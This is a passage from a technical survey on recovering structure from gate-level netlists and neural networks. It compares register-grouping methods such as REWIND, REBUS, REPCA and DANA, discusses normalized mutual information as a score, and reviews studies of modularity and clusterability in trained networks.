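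Partitioning results are no easier to reproduce than those of the other work surveyed. Hong and colleagues released their layout-based partitioning tool, but the assistants could not reproduce its key results. The survey's list of public artifacts includes nothing from the papers by Couch, Weber, Werner or Cakir and Malik. Testing the figure of over 90 per cent on a netlist with merged logic or recovery errors would probably require rebuilding the method first.

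## Grouping gates by similar surroundings and shared control signals

The flip-flops in a register often lack the dense wiring that gives a cluster a low n-cut and a high Q. Suppose an eight-bit register A passes its contents to a second register B, with an inverter between each bit of A and the matching bit of B. Without the clock and control signals, the graph has 16 flip-flops, 8 inverters and 16 edges, which form eight separate strands of one flip-flop from A, one inverter and one flip-flop from B. Making each strand a cluster gives an n-cut of 0 and a Q of 0.88, so a method that minimizes the cut would split both registers into single bits. The designer's division into A, the inverters and B cuts every edge, so its n-cut is 3, the worst possible for three clusters, and its Q is −0.38.

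The flip-flops of A do have similar surroundings. Each feeds the same kind of logic, and all eight usually share an enable signal. When this signal is 1, a flip-flop stores a new value, and when it is 0, the flip-flop keeps the old one. Rao and Sisco (2024), in *Register Aggregation for Hardware Decompilation*, point out that the bits of such a register can be completely independent of each other. In a counter, by contrast, each bit depends on all the lower ones.

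Rao and Sisco grouped flip-flops by enable signal in 13 circuits, and their results show the limits of using that signal alone. In one multiplier, all twelve registers share an enable, so the method merged them into a single 131-bit register. The method also can't group flip-flops that have no enable input. Other researchers have therefore looked for further signs that flip-flops belong together.

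### Comparing the logic behind each signal

In *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering*, Meade, Shamsi and colleagues (2018) tried to recover words, the groups of signals that carry the bits of one value. They expected a circuit to treat all the bits of a word in much the same way, so the gates feeding one bit should resemble those feeding the next.

Their simplest method, REWIND, traces the logic behind each signal back through a few levels of gates and gives each pair of signals a similarity score from 0 to 1. It picks an ungrouped signal at random, adds every other ungrouped signal whose similarity to the first passes a threshold, and calls the group a word. It repeats this until no ungrouped signals are left.

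Comparing so many pairs is slow. A second method, REBUS, starts from words that the engineer already knows, such as the circuit's inputs. For two signals in a known word, it compares the signals they feed and merges those that are similar enough. Each merge gives REBUS new pairs to follow, so it finds more words along the flow of data through the circuit.

The third method, REPCA, describes each signal by numbers and looks for signals with similar descriptions:

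1. Record structural features of each signal, including its gate type, how many gates lie within various distances before and after it, how far away the nearest flip-flops are, and how many clock cycles separate it from the circuit's inputs and outputs.
2. Reduce the features with principal component analysis. Many of them rise and fall together, so the analysis replaces them with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between signals as possible. Meade and colleagues kept three, which makes each signal a point in three-dimensional space.
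3. Choose a cutoff distance from the expected number of words. With 100 words of equal size, about one pair of signals in 100 belongs to the same word, so the cutoff is the distance that about 1 per cent of randomly sampled pairs fall below.
4. Pick an ungrouped signal, group it with all ungrouped signals within the cutoff, and repeat.

### Scoring a grouping

Meade and colleagues warn that scoring these methods by the number of words they recover can be very misleading. If a method puts all the bits of registers A and B in one group, someone could argue that it found both registers, even though it did not separate them.

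They used normalized mutual information (NMI) instead, which compares the whole partition with the correct one. It depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain we are about which group a randomly chosen flip-flop belongs to. For a partition P of N flip-flops into clusters of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on,

H(P) = −Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) log₂(nᵢ/N)

Two equal clusters have an entropy of 1 bit, and four equal clusters have 2 bits. The mutual information I(T, P) is the amount by which knowing a flip-flop's cluster in P reduces the uncertainty about its register in the correct partition T:

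I(T, P) = Σᵢⱼ (nᵢⱼ/N) log₂(N nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ mⱼ))

where mⱼ is the size of register j and nᵢⱼ is the number of its flip-flops in cluster i. *Generalized Measures for the Evaluation of Community Detection Methods* (2013) gives the usual normalization, which divides by the average of the two entropies:

NMI = 2 I(T, P) / (H(T) + H(P))

The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the clusters contain no information about the registers. For the 16 flip-flops of A and B, it works out as follows:

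| Grouping | NMI |
|---|---:|
| A and B, each complete | 1 |
| A complete, B split into two halves | 0.80 |
| One flip-flop of B placed with A | 0.72 |
| Every flip-flop alone | 0.40 |
| All 16 flip-flops together | 0 |
| Eight strands, each with one bit of A and one of B | 0 |

The merger lowers NMI, though it would raise a count of recovered words. But NMI is still 0.40 for a partition that groups nothing, and this score can be much higher on a circuit with many registers. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) argue in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that the measure is biased, partly because its normalization depends on the algorithm's output. In their tests of community detection algorithms, the bias significantly affected which algorithm looked best.

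### How well the comparison of logic worked

Meade and colleagues tested their methods on two encryption circuits, AES and RSA, and two small processors, the MSP430 and the MC8051. As a baseline, they grouped flip-flops by control signals alone. The table gives the average NMI over many parameter settings, or a range where that average depended on the number of gate levels compared. The last column is calculated from the entropies they report for the correct partitions, assuming natural logarithms.

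| Circuit | Flip-flops | Words | Control signals | REWIND | REBUS | REPCA | Every flip-flop alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AES | 6,720 | 405 | 0.19 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| MSP430 | 734 | 133 | 0.59 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| MC8051 | 578 | 121 | 0.47 | 0.57–0.82 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| RSA | 295 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

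REBUS appears to be the best method on three of the four circuits, but its scores there are almost the same as those from putting every flip-flop in its own group. The averages therefore don't show that REBUS recovered much, though it may have formed some correct groups, since a partition that mixes correct groups with errors can get the same score. The clearest success is the baseline's score of 0.90 on RSA, where control signals alone were enough, but the same baseline scored only 0.19 on AES.

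The methods also need information that an engineer may not have. REWIND's score on the processors depended heavily on the threshold and the number of levels. REPCA worked best when the expected number of words was close to the true number, which Meade and colleagues concede may be hard to guess. REWIND was also slow. It took about 76 minutes on AES when it compared five levels of gates, while REBUS took 15 seconds.

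Later work has used NMI in the same way. Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information*, combined structural similarity with physical closeness on programmable chips and reached an average NMI of 0.73 over 13 designs. They interpret an NMI of 0.5 or more as significant recovery of the hierarchy. A partition that groups nothing would score at least 0.5 on all four of Meade and colleagues' circuits.

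### DANA

Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, set out to avoid thresholds that the user has to choose. Their tool, DANA, groups only flip-flops and similar storage elements. It ignores what the logic between them computes and works in five steps:

1. Remove the gates between flip-flops, and draw an arrow from one flip-flop to another wherever data can flow between them without passing through a third.
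2. Set two rules for every group. Its flip-flops must have the same clock and control signals, and they must belong to the same stage of the data flow. DANA estimates the stages by assuming that all flip-flops fed by the same flip-flop share a stage, as do all those that feed the same flip-flop, and then resolving conflicts.
3. Start with each flip-flop in its own group and apply nine merging and splitting procedures in every combination of two. Some merge groups that have the same preceding groups, the same following groups or the same control signals. Others split a group whose members have different neighbours.
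4. Let the resulting partitions vote. Groups that occur in many of them win, but among candidates with nearly equal votes, DANA prefers the one that leaves the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight.
5. Return to step 3 with the winning partition, and stop when a partition occurs for the second time.

Repeating the grouping matters because each group provides evidence for others. For example, suppose an adder replaces the inverters between A and B, so that B stores A plus a constant, and the two registers have different enable signals. At first the flip-flops of A have different followers, since the lowest bit of A can affect all eight bits of B and the highest bit can affect only one. The control signals are still enough to group A and to group B. In the next round B counts as a single group, so every bit of A has the same following group, and the data flow also supports grouping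 the bits of A. If A and B shared an enable signal, the stage rule would still keep them apart.

Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine open-source designs: five encryption and hashing circuits, three processors, and OpenTitan, a complete security chip. They synthesized each design once for a custom chip and once for a programmable one. NMI was at least 0.90 on 13 of the 18 netlists and 0.67 on the worst. DANA processed the largest netlist, which had 22,134 flip-flops, in less than three minutes on a server.

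The weaker scores came from registers that DANA merged or split. The DES encryption circuit has separate registers for each of its 16 rounds, all with the same clock and control signals, so those signals could not distinguish them. DANA separated the rounds but merged each round's 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into one 120-bit group. The NMI was still 2 × 4/(4 + 5.5), or 0.84, because knowing a flip-flop's round provides 4 of the roughly 5.5 bits needed to identify its register. Putting every flip-flop in its own group would score about 0.67.

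A second measure, purity, is the share of flip-flops that belong to the most common register in their cluster. Merging registers lowers it, and for DES it was only 0.48. But purity doesn't penalize splitting a register, so putting every flip-flop in its own cluster gives a perfect 1. On the custom-chip version of the SHA-3 hashing circuit, DANA split one large register into a chain of pieces of about 32 bits, and purity was 0.99 while NMI was 0.67.

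DANA has a second mode in which the user supplies expected register sizes, for instance from a datasheet. This raised the NMI to 0.98 for DES and 0.92 for SHA-3. Albartus and colleagues argue that even the original results were not wrong, since an analyst could see the 16 rounds of DES or recognize the SHA-3 pieces as one unit. That is reasonable if the analyst knows what the circuit is, but on an unknown chip there would be no score to show that a 120-bit group was really three registers.

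Albartus and colleagues also tried merging and splitting groups by the shape of the logic around them, but this made DANA's results worse. That shape is close to what Meade and colleagues compared. Albartus and colleagues tested the approach only as an addition to the other procedures, so it may still be useful in other methods.

Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, gave DANA known structures, such as adders and memory blocks, as a starting point. On their benchmarks for programmable chips, NMI rose by up to 0.14 and purity by up to 0.30, although most gains were small. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of this later study but not those of the original DANA paper. In *Obfuscating the Hierarchy of a Digital IP* (2022), a design altered to mislead DANA made it group registers incorrectly.

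Register groups can help an engineer find larger modules. In OpenTitan, Albartus and colleagues kept only the groups with the sizes they expected for encryption and hashing, which left nine registers. The direct connections between these registers divided them into four sets. The researchers identified one set as the AES encryption module and another as the SHA-256 hashing module using only sizes and connections, and the official documentation confirmed both. Connections between groups helped identify modules here once the gates had been grouped by similarity.

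### What counts as the right answer?

All these scores require a correct partition for comparison, which researchers get from the designer's source code. Albartus and colleagues kept the register names during synthesis and grouped flip-flops by name to make this partition. Researchers who group neurons by similar connections have no such source code.

Even for a chip, the reference partition may be only one of several reasonable answers. A designer can declare one 16-bit register or two eight-bit registers and get the same netlist. Rao and Sisco's method joined two 32-bit registers and a single bit into one 65-bit register, and the circuit behaved the same because all three shared an enable signal. Albartus and colleagues call their reference partitions approximations. In OpenTitan, they expected a 512-bit message register in the authentication module, but the specification describes sixteen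 32-bit registers.

Some structures have no clear reference. Meade and colleagues note that words, like modules, can share signals after synthesis. Klix and colleagues could not score their groups of multiplexers, switches that select one of several inputs, because synthesis software creates multiplexers from code that does not explicitly include them.

Another test of a partition is whether it helps someone recover the design. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, cut netlists into pieces and had a language model rewrite each piece as compact hardware code. They grouped related flip-flops much as DANA does and gave the model all the logic that determines each group's next values. A run succeeded if a formal tool proved the final code equivalent to the netlist and the code had less than 40 per cent as many Boolean operators as the netlist.

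Using the model Claude Sonnet 5.5, they compared register groups with other ways of dividing two circuits of about 900 and 1,200 gates. With register groups, five of six runs succeeded on the smaller circuit and all three on the larger. No run succeeded with balanced partitions, minimum-cut partitions or clusters from Leiden, a community detection algorithm, even though the formal tool checked every piece.

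Part of the advantage probably comes from keeping each calculation whole, since a graph partition can split one. But when Efe and colleagues kept the logic for each flip-flop whole without grouping related bits, the model removed only 33 to 49 per cent of the operators on the smaller circuit, which suggests that the grouping itself helped. The evidence comes from only two circuits, and the final version of their system, which handles the pieces in parallel, succeeded in only one of six runs on them. On the larger circuit, copies of shared logic remained after the clean-up and made the code too long to count as a success.

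## Grouping neurons by similar connections or similar behaviour

Neurons in the same layer, like the flip-flops of a register, have no edges between them but may have similar neighbours. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) was an early attempt at community detection in trained networks. It grouped neurons that connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after.

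### Similar connections

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network with an L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero.
2. Count every weight whose absolute value reaches a threshold as a connection, and ignore the rest. Remove any neuron that has no connections left.
3. Describe each group c in a layer by its share of the layer's neurons, π_c, and by two connection profiles. The number τ_{c,i} is the probability that a connection into the group comes from neuron i in the previous layer, and τ′_{c,j} is the probability that a connection out of the group goes to neuron j in the next layer.
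4. Start from random values and alternate between two calculations. One uses the profiles to work out how probable it is that each neuron belongs to each group, and the other uses those probabilities to update the profiles. Statisticians call this the EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm.
5. Repeat the search from ten random starts, keep the result that fits best, and put each neuron in its most probable group.

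The probability that a neuron belongs to group c is proportional to π_c multiplied by the profile values for all the neuron's connections. For example, suppose a neuron receives connections from inputs 1, 2 and 3. A group that draws equally on those three inputs contributes a factor of (1/3)³ = 1/27, while a group that draws equally on six inputs, including those three, contributes (1/6)³ = 1/216. If the groups are equally large and have the same outgoing profile, the neuron is eight times as likely to belong to the three-input group.

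Groups confined to one layer have no internal edges, so their Q on the ordinary weight graph is always negative. Watanabe and colleagues therefore computed Q on a modified adjacency matrix. Its entry for neurons i and j is the number of neurons that connect to both, and its diagonal is zero. Neurons that share many partners become strongly linked, so grouping them can raise Q.

Layers still affect the score. A network with three layers of 45 neurons, fully connected between adjacent layers, has no pattern in its connections, yet Q on the modified graph is about 0.33 if each layer is one group. If the network instead consists of three separate parts, each with 15 neurons per layer, and each layer within each part is a group, Q is about 0.54. A moderately high value on this graph is therefore weak evidence of structure.

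### Tests on data with known parts

To test the method, Watanabe and colleagues generated data from three small random networks with no connections between them. Each had 15 inputs, 15 hidden neurons and 15 outputs. They then trained one network, with 45 neurons per layer, on the combined data. Their method divided the trained network into three independent networks that matched the three sources.

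Watanabe and colleagues then made the sources depend on each other by adding bundles of connections between randomly chosen groups in adjacent layers. The method still recovered the groups almost correctly with up to seven extra bundles and began to fail at eight. The three sources, with three layers each, had only six bundles of their own, so when seven were added, more than half of the bundles were extra. Groups can evidently keep recognizable connection profiles when they are no longer separate. However, the paper shows only one network for each number of bundles, so the exact point of failure may be due to chance.

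They also tested whether Q predicts generalization error, the error on data not used in training. They trained 300 networks on data from independent sources and compared each network's Q with its error, using nine combinations of penalty and threshold. In eight of the nine, networks with a higher Q tended to have a lower error. At one intermediate setting the correlation was −0.58, so Q accounted for about a third of the variation in error. In the ninth combination the correlation was 0.04.

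The correlation depended on the data. When Watanabe and colleagues mixed the inputs of the three sources, it stayed near −0.6 up to a mixing level of 0.5, then weakened to −0.33 at 0.6 and about zero at 0.8. It was also about zero (−0.028) for 300 networks trained on real statistics from 1,905 Japanese municipalities.

This pattern arises because, when the data come from independent sources, any connection from one source's inputs to another's outputs can only add error, and it also lowers Q. Q then indicates how well the network has learned a division that exists in the data. The municipal data may have no such division, and the experiment gives no reason to expect a more modular network to generalize better on it.

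### Upstream and downstream similarity

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compares neurons by their behaviour rather than their connections. It distinguishes upstream measures, which describe how neurons respond to inputs, from downstream measures, which describe how neurons affect outputs. Each measure gives a similarity Sᵢⱼ for every pair of neurons in a hidden layer. Sᵢⱼ is the absolute value of an average over test images, and the table shows the quantity averaged. Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, h̄ᵢ is its mean, xₚ is an input pixel and yₒ is an output. The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce.

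| Measure | Family | Quantity averaged | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ) | their activations rise and fall together, or in opposition |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | Σₚ (∂hᵢ/∂xₚ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₚ) | small changes to the same pixels affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ) | small changes to either affect the same outputs |
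| Loss Hessian | Downstream | ∂²loss/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ | the effect of one on the loss depends on the activation of the other |

Each of the four measures also has a normalized version, which divides Sᵢⱼ by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ) so that a few highly variable neurons do not dominate. For each of the resulting eight measures, Lange and colleagues treated the similarities as a weighted graph and searched for the partition with the highest Q.

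A layer of four neurons shows how the two families can conflict. Neurons a and b respond to one pen stroke, and c and d respond to another that occurs independently. Neurons a and c raise the output for "3", while b and d raise the output for "8". The upstream graph has edges a–b and c–d, so its best partition is {a, b} and {c, d}. The downstream graph has edges a–c and b–d, so its best partition is {a, c} and {b, d}. Each partition has a Q of 0.5 on its own graph and −0.5 on the other. Both partitions describe the layer correctly, but the Q of one does not indicate that the other exists.

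Combining the two kinds of information does not resolve the conflict. The modified matrix of Watanabe and colleagues counts shared partners on both sides. If each stroke is a single input, the matrix joins the four neurons in a ring. No partition of this ring has a Q above 0, so the combined graph has no communities, even though each kind of information gives a clear grouping on its own.

Recent methods differ in which weights they use to compare neurons. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) clusters neurons by their incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together, so it can replace each cluster with a single neuron. In preliminary experiments for that method, the outgoing weights were useful for detecting similar neurons. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*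 (2025) compares only the incoming weights.

### Dropout and weight penalties

Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings of dropout, an L1 penalty or an L2 penalty (on the squared weights). They discarded the 21 networks that classified less than 80 per cent of test images correctly and analysed the remaining 249, along with 500 untrained networks for comparison.

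Dropout raised Q more than the L1 or L2 penalty did, especially on the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. They had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The L2 penalty also raised Q, though they had expected it to make little difference. They had expected the L1 penalty to produce separate sparse subnetworks, but its effect was weak and similar to that of the L2 penalty, possibly because the two penalties made the weights about equally sparse.

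Dropout hardly changed the number of clusters, so the rise in Q came from a sharper contrast between neurons in the same cluster and neurons in different ones. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes neurons within a cluster behave like near-copies. The network could then lose one of them and still pass on the same information. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout lowers the n-cut of weight graphs (see the next section). They did not test the redundancy directly, for example by removing supposed copies, but it fits the evidence. Under this explanation, Q can rise because several neurons do the same job, without any new division of labour.

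The number of clusters is also a poor indicator of learning, because training mostly left it unchanged. The search usually found between two and six clusters per layer.

### How far the measures agree

Lange and colleagues then compared the clusters that the eight measures produced for the same layer of the same network. They used a score that is low when two partitions are unrelated and high when one predicts the other well. The upstream measures generally agreed with each other, as did the downstream measures, but agreement between the two families was low.

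Untrained networks already had this split, and training reduced it slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures also existed before training, so it is not evidence of learned modules. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training and was weak unless the regularization was fairly strong. With a strong L1 penalty, the upstream clusters agreed moderately with those from the unnormalized downstream measures.

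The study tested only small networks on one task, MNIST, which Lange and colleagues acknowledge may not have a meaningful modular solution. They also question whether the chance model behind Q suits similarity graphs. In a random graph, whether a and b are connected has no bearing on whether both connect to c. But two neurons with almost identical activations must have almost the same correlation with every other neuron. Some clumping is therefore built into any similarity graph, so the untrained networks are a better baseline than a Q of zero.

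### Communities in activation patterns

*On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (Mostafa and Mondal, 2021) follows communities of neurons through training. For each class of images, such as the digit 3, Mostafa and Mondal selected the 50 neurons in a layer with the highest average activation. They drew an edge between any two neurons selected for the same class, weighted by the share of that class's images on which both exceeded their own averages, and summed these weights over all classes. They built one such graph for every hidden layer at each of 20 points during training.

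As training progressed, the classes shared fewer neurons. In the first layer of a network trained on MNIST, the number of neurons selected for only one digit rose from 110 to 156. Mostafa and Mondal treated the neurons selected for each class as a community and compared Q with training accuracy. They used versions of Q that allow a neuron to belong to several communities, because these communities overlap. They also computed the ordinary Q and tried a partition from the Kernighan–Lin algorithm. The table shows the correlations with accuracy for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

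| Hidden layer | Weighted Q with overlaps | Ordinary Q | Kernighan–Lin partition |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.01 | −0.29 |
| 6 | 0.02 | −0.49 | −0.01 |

Mostafa and Mondal conclude that modularity is closely related to performance. The overlapping versions of Q support this in most layers of the networks trained on correct labels. But in layers 4 and 5, the correlation is strong, absent or negative depending on the version of Q and the partition.

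Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret. Each comes from 20 points in the training of one network. Accuracy usually rises during training, so it will correlate with anything else that rises or falls steadily. Watanabe and colleagues compared 300 finished networks, which is a better test of whether more modular networks perform better. The way the graph is built also favours communities based on classes, because an edge can connect only neurons selected for the same class. If the classes share fewer neurons, the class communities will tend to separate.

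As a control, Mostafa and Mondal trained networks on MNIST and on a set of clothing images, with randomly assigned labels. These networks learned almost nothing, reaching training accuracies of 12 and 11 per cent with ten classes. On the MNIST version, the correlations still ranged from −0.76 to 0.48 depending on the layer and the version of Q. With 20 independent points, a correlation beyond ±0.44 would occur by chance about one time in 20, but successive points in one training run are not independent. Moderate correlations can therefore arise in this design without any useful learning.

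The study does not compare its values of Q with those of random groups of neurons. Liu (2025) made that comparison in *No Clustering, No Routing* for neurons that strongly affect how two language models predict rare words. The activation graphs of these neurons had a Q between 0.03 and 0.11, about the same as the graphs of randomly chosen neurons.

### One network, several partitions

Good and colleagues found that different partitions of a single graph can have nearly equal modularity (Q). The disagreement between upstream and downstream clusters is a separate problem, because it arises between graphs built from different definitions of similarity. Repeated runs cannot resolve it, since each graph can have an equally stable partition that contradicts the other's. A high Q therefore cannot identify a unique set of modules in a network.

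The score Q also depends on which graph is used. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as input, trained so that two groups of neurons carried independent information. Q for these groups was higher when computed from the correlations between neurons' activations than from the weights of the same networks.

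More recent work has tested how much the definition matters in large models. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of a million texts, they picked the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer. They linked neurons that were picked together unusually often and divided the resulting graph with the Leiden algorithm. They counted the texts for which some group was both necessary and sufficient in at least one layer. A group was necessary if removing it changed the model's prediction of the next word, and sufficient if keeping it while removing nearly all other neurons in the tested layers left the prediction largely intact.

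They repeated the procedure with several ways of scoring neurons:

| Score used to pick neurons | Share of texts with a necessary and sufficient group |
|---|---:|
| Activation × effect on the prediction | 9.9% |
| Effect on the prediction only | 6.3% |
| Activation only (three versions) | 2.5–2.7% |
| Groups from the top row with their neurons shuffled | 2.9% |

The groups based on activation alone did no better than shuffled groups. But the test measures effects on the model's output, so it favours scores that account for those effects. Groups of neurons that respond to the same inputs could still be useful for studying how the model represents a text.

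In a larger run with ten million texts, Shilov and colleagues used the best score and varied the parameter that controls group size. The partition from the best single setting covered 5.7 per cent of texts, while pooling the groups from six settings covered 10.3 per cent, because each setting produced some useful groups that the others missed.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split between inputs and outputs in two Gemma-2 language models. They studied features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that a second network learns to pick out. They gave each feature an input score for how well the words that activate it match the words associated with it, and an output score for how much amplifying it made the model favour those associated words. Few features scored high on both. High input scores typically appeared in the first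 half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, so the better definition of similarity may depend on layer depth. This evidence is indirect because they scored features individually and did not cluster them.

All the partitions so far put whole neurons into groups. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, questioned this restriction. They trained recurrent networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and tried to separate two tasks that share no computations. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Their index of separation is high if switching off one part of the network harms only one task and switching off another part harms only the other.

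In networks whose neurons used the tanh function, a smooth curve that flattens at both ends, groups of neurons chosen by their activity in each task scored 0.00, and an algorithm that searched for a better assignment reached only 0.08. Saha and colleagues then looked for weighted combinations of neurons to switch off instead. These scored 0.37 when they had to be at right angles to each other and 0.47 without that condition. In networks that used the softplus function instead of tanh, groups of whole neurons already scored 0.59.

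Saha and colleagues had to choose the two tasks in advance and fit the combinations to them, whereas community detection needs no such labels. Their result still shows that two functions can be separable in a network even if no grouping of its neurons separates them, so a failed search for clusters does not rule out separable functions.

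## Spectral clustering of trained image classifiers

The methods in the previous section mostly grouped neurons within a layer. Filan and colleagues clustered the whole weight graph, so their clusters can span several layers, as a module in a chip spans several levels of gates. Their 2021 study remains the main source of measurements on image classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Its precursor, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found that pruned fully connected networks were often more clusterable than random networks with the same weights, and much more so after training with dropout. The 2021 study added convolutional networks, including large models trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

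Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide each network into 12 clusters. They judged relative clusterability by how often a shuffled copy had an n-cut as low as the original's, using 50 copies per network, or 100 for the ImageNet models. A trained network no different from its 50 copies would still have the lowest n-cut about one time in 51, so a test based on this ranking cannot give a p-value below about 0.02 with 50 copies, or 0.01 with 100.

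The p-value indicates how confidently a network can be told apart from its shuffled copies, but not how much its n-cut differs from theirs. In a large network, the copies' n-cuts can be so close together that even a tiny difference is easy to detect. Someone who wants to study a network cluster by cluster also needs to know the size of the difference.

### Fully connected networks

On MNIST, the pruned networks had an n-cut of 8.88, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. With dropout, the figures were 8.35 and 9.25. Dividing by 12 gives the approximate share of edge weight that crosses cluster boundaries:

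| Pruned network, trained on MNIST | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Weight crossing boundaries | Same, shuffled copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without dropout | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% |
| With dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |

The effect is reliable but small. Even in the networks trained with dropout, an average cluster has 70 per cent of its edge weight on connections to other clusters, so studying one cluster alone would ignore most of its neurons' inputs and outputs. By comparison, only about 2 per cent of the nets in the 32-bit multiplier described earlier cross its boundary.

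Most of the apparent structure is also present in the shuffled copies. If the clusters were unrelated to the edges, about 92 per cent of their weight would cross boundaries. In the shuffled copies, the share is 15 percentage points lower, because they have layers and missing connections and because the algorithm searches for a good partition. The learned arrangement of the weights lowers the share by a further 2.5 points without dropout and 7.5 points with it. If the clusters have equal volumes, Q is 0.18 without dropout and 0.22 with it, well below the rule-of-thumb threshold of 0.3.

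The copies of the two kinds of network score almost the same, so the advantage of dropout must come from where the weights are, not from sparser wiring or a different mix of weight sizes.

Near-copies of neurons, which Lange and colleagues proposed as an explanation, could produce this. For example, two layers of four neurons might have eight connections of equal weight between them. If the first two neurons in each layer are copies of each other, and so are the last two, the connections can form two separate blocks of four neurons, and the n-cut for two clusters is 0. The same eight connections can instead form a single ring through all eight neurons. Dividing the ring in two cuts at least two connections, and the best n-cut is 0.5. Duplication therefore lowers the n-cut in this example, even though the two blocks need not do different jobs. Lange and colleagues conclude that the effect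 of dropout on their own measure "has little to do with the common-sense definition" of a module.

The result also depends on the number of clusters. When Filan and colleagues divided the networks into two clusters instead of 12, they found no significant difference from the shuffled copies. This is evidence against the idea that training splits a network into two large, fairly independent halves.

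It is still compatible with weak grouping on a smaller scale. Suppose a network has 12 equal groups with 70 per cent of their weight crossing boundaries, spread evenly over the other 11 groups. If we combine the groups into two sets of six, each group sends six elevenths of that outside weight to the other set, so 38 per cent of the weight crosses the new boundary. For groups that start at 77 per cent, the figure is 42 per cent. Combining the groups therefore shrinks a gap of 7.5 points to about 4, and would shrink the 2.5-point gap without dropout to less than 1.5. In a real comparison, the algorithm would also look for the best two-way division of each shuffled copy, which could hide the remaining gap.

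The choice of 12 clusters is arbitrary, since nobody knows how many modules an image classifier has. If a result holds for 12 clusters but disappears for two, it is best described as a result about small clusters.

### Possible causes

Filan and colleagues found that trained networks were typically more clusterable (had a lower n-cut) than randomly initialized ones. That comparison is hard to interpret because training changes the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement. A few large weights among many small ones make a graph easier to divide, even if their positions are random.

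Pruning might also explain the low n-cut, but sparsity alone does not guarantee one. In sparse graphs called expanders, for example, every large group of nodes has many edges to the rest. The comparison with shuffled copies shows that weight sizes and sparsity are not the whole explanation, so something else must lower the n-cut of a pruned network.

A pruned network's clusterability could come from the pattern of surviving connections or from the placement of the strong weights among them. To separate the two, Filan (2024) compares the pruned networks with two kinds of shuffled copies in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a dissertation that includes the clusterability study. The first kind shuffles every entry in a layer, including the zeros, while the second shuffles only the non-zero weights, so that every pruned connection stays pruned. Any difference in clusterability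 between the two kinds of copies reflects the wiring that pruning left behind. If the network itself differs from the second kind, this shows that strong weights occupy particular places within that wiring.

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on random data to separate the effects of learning from those of the training procedure. If labels are random and there are too many examples to memorize, the optimizer still changes the weights and pruning still removes the smallest, but the network cannot learn the task, so any extra clusterability would have to come from the training procedure. If the random dataset is small enough to memorize, the network can fit it without finding any general pattern. Extra clusterability would then show that fitting examples is enough to produce clusters, which need not reflect real categories in the data.

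Other experiments changed the task to test whether separable problems produce separable networks. The "halves" datasets combined two images side by side. In one version both images belonged to the same class, so either half was enough to identify it, while in the other they belonged to different classes. A network might then process each half separately before combining the results, which would favour two groups of neurons in the early layers. For convolutional networks, the two images went into separate input channels instead. The results on paired images were inconclusive, so they give little support to the idea that the n-cut reveals the parts of a task.

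The mixed datasets tested a similar idea with different kinds of images. In one, every class contained both MNIST digits and images from LINES. In the other, classes 0 to 4 came from LINES and classes 5 to 9 from MNIST, so the two kinds of image did not have to share any outputs. If separate kinds of input led to separate groups of neurons, the second version should give the clearest division. Each condition had five networks, all trained without dropout. Five networks are enough to detect a large effect, but variation between training runs could hide a small one.

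In image tasks, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always blank. Both facts could affect which weights survive training, whatever the network does with the image. In polynomial regression, the network learns to calculate polynomials, whose inputs have no such layout, so clusterability on this task cannot come from it. This tests only whether images are necessary for clusterability. Finding clusters here would not explain where the clusters in an image classifier come from.

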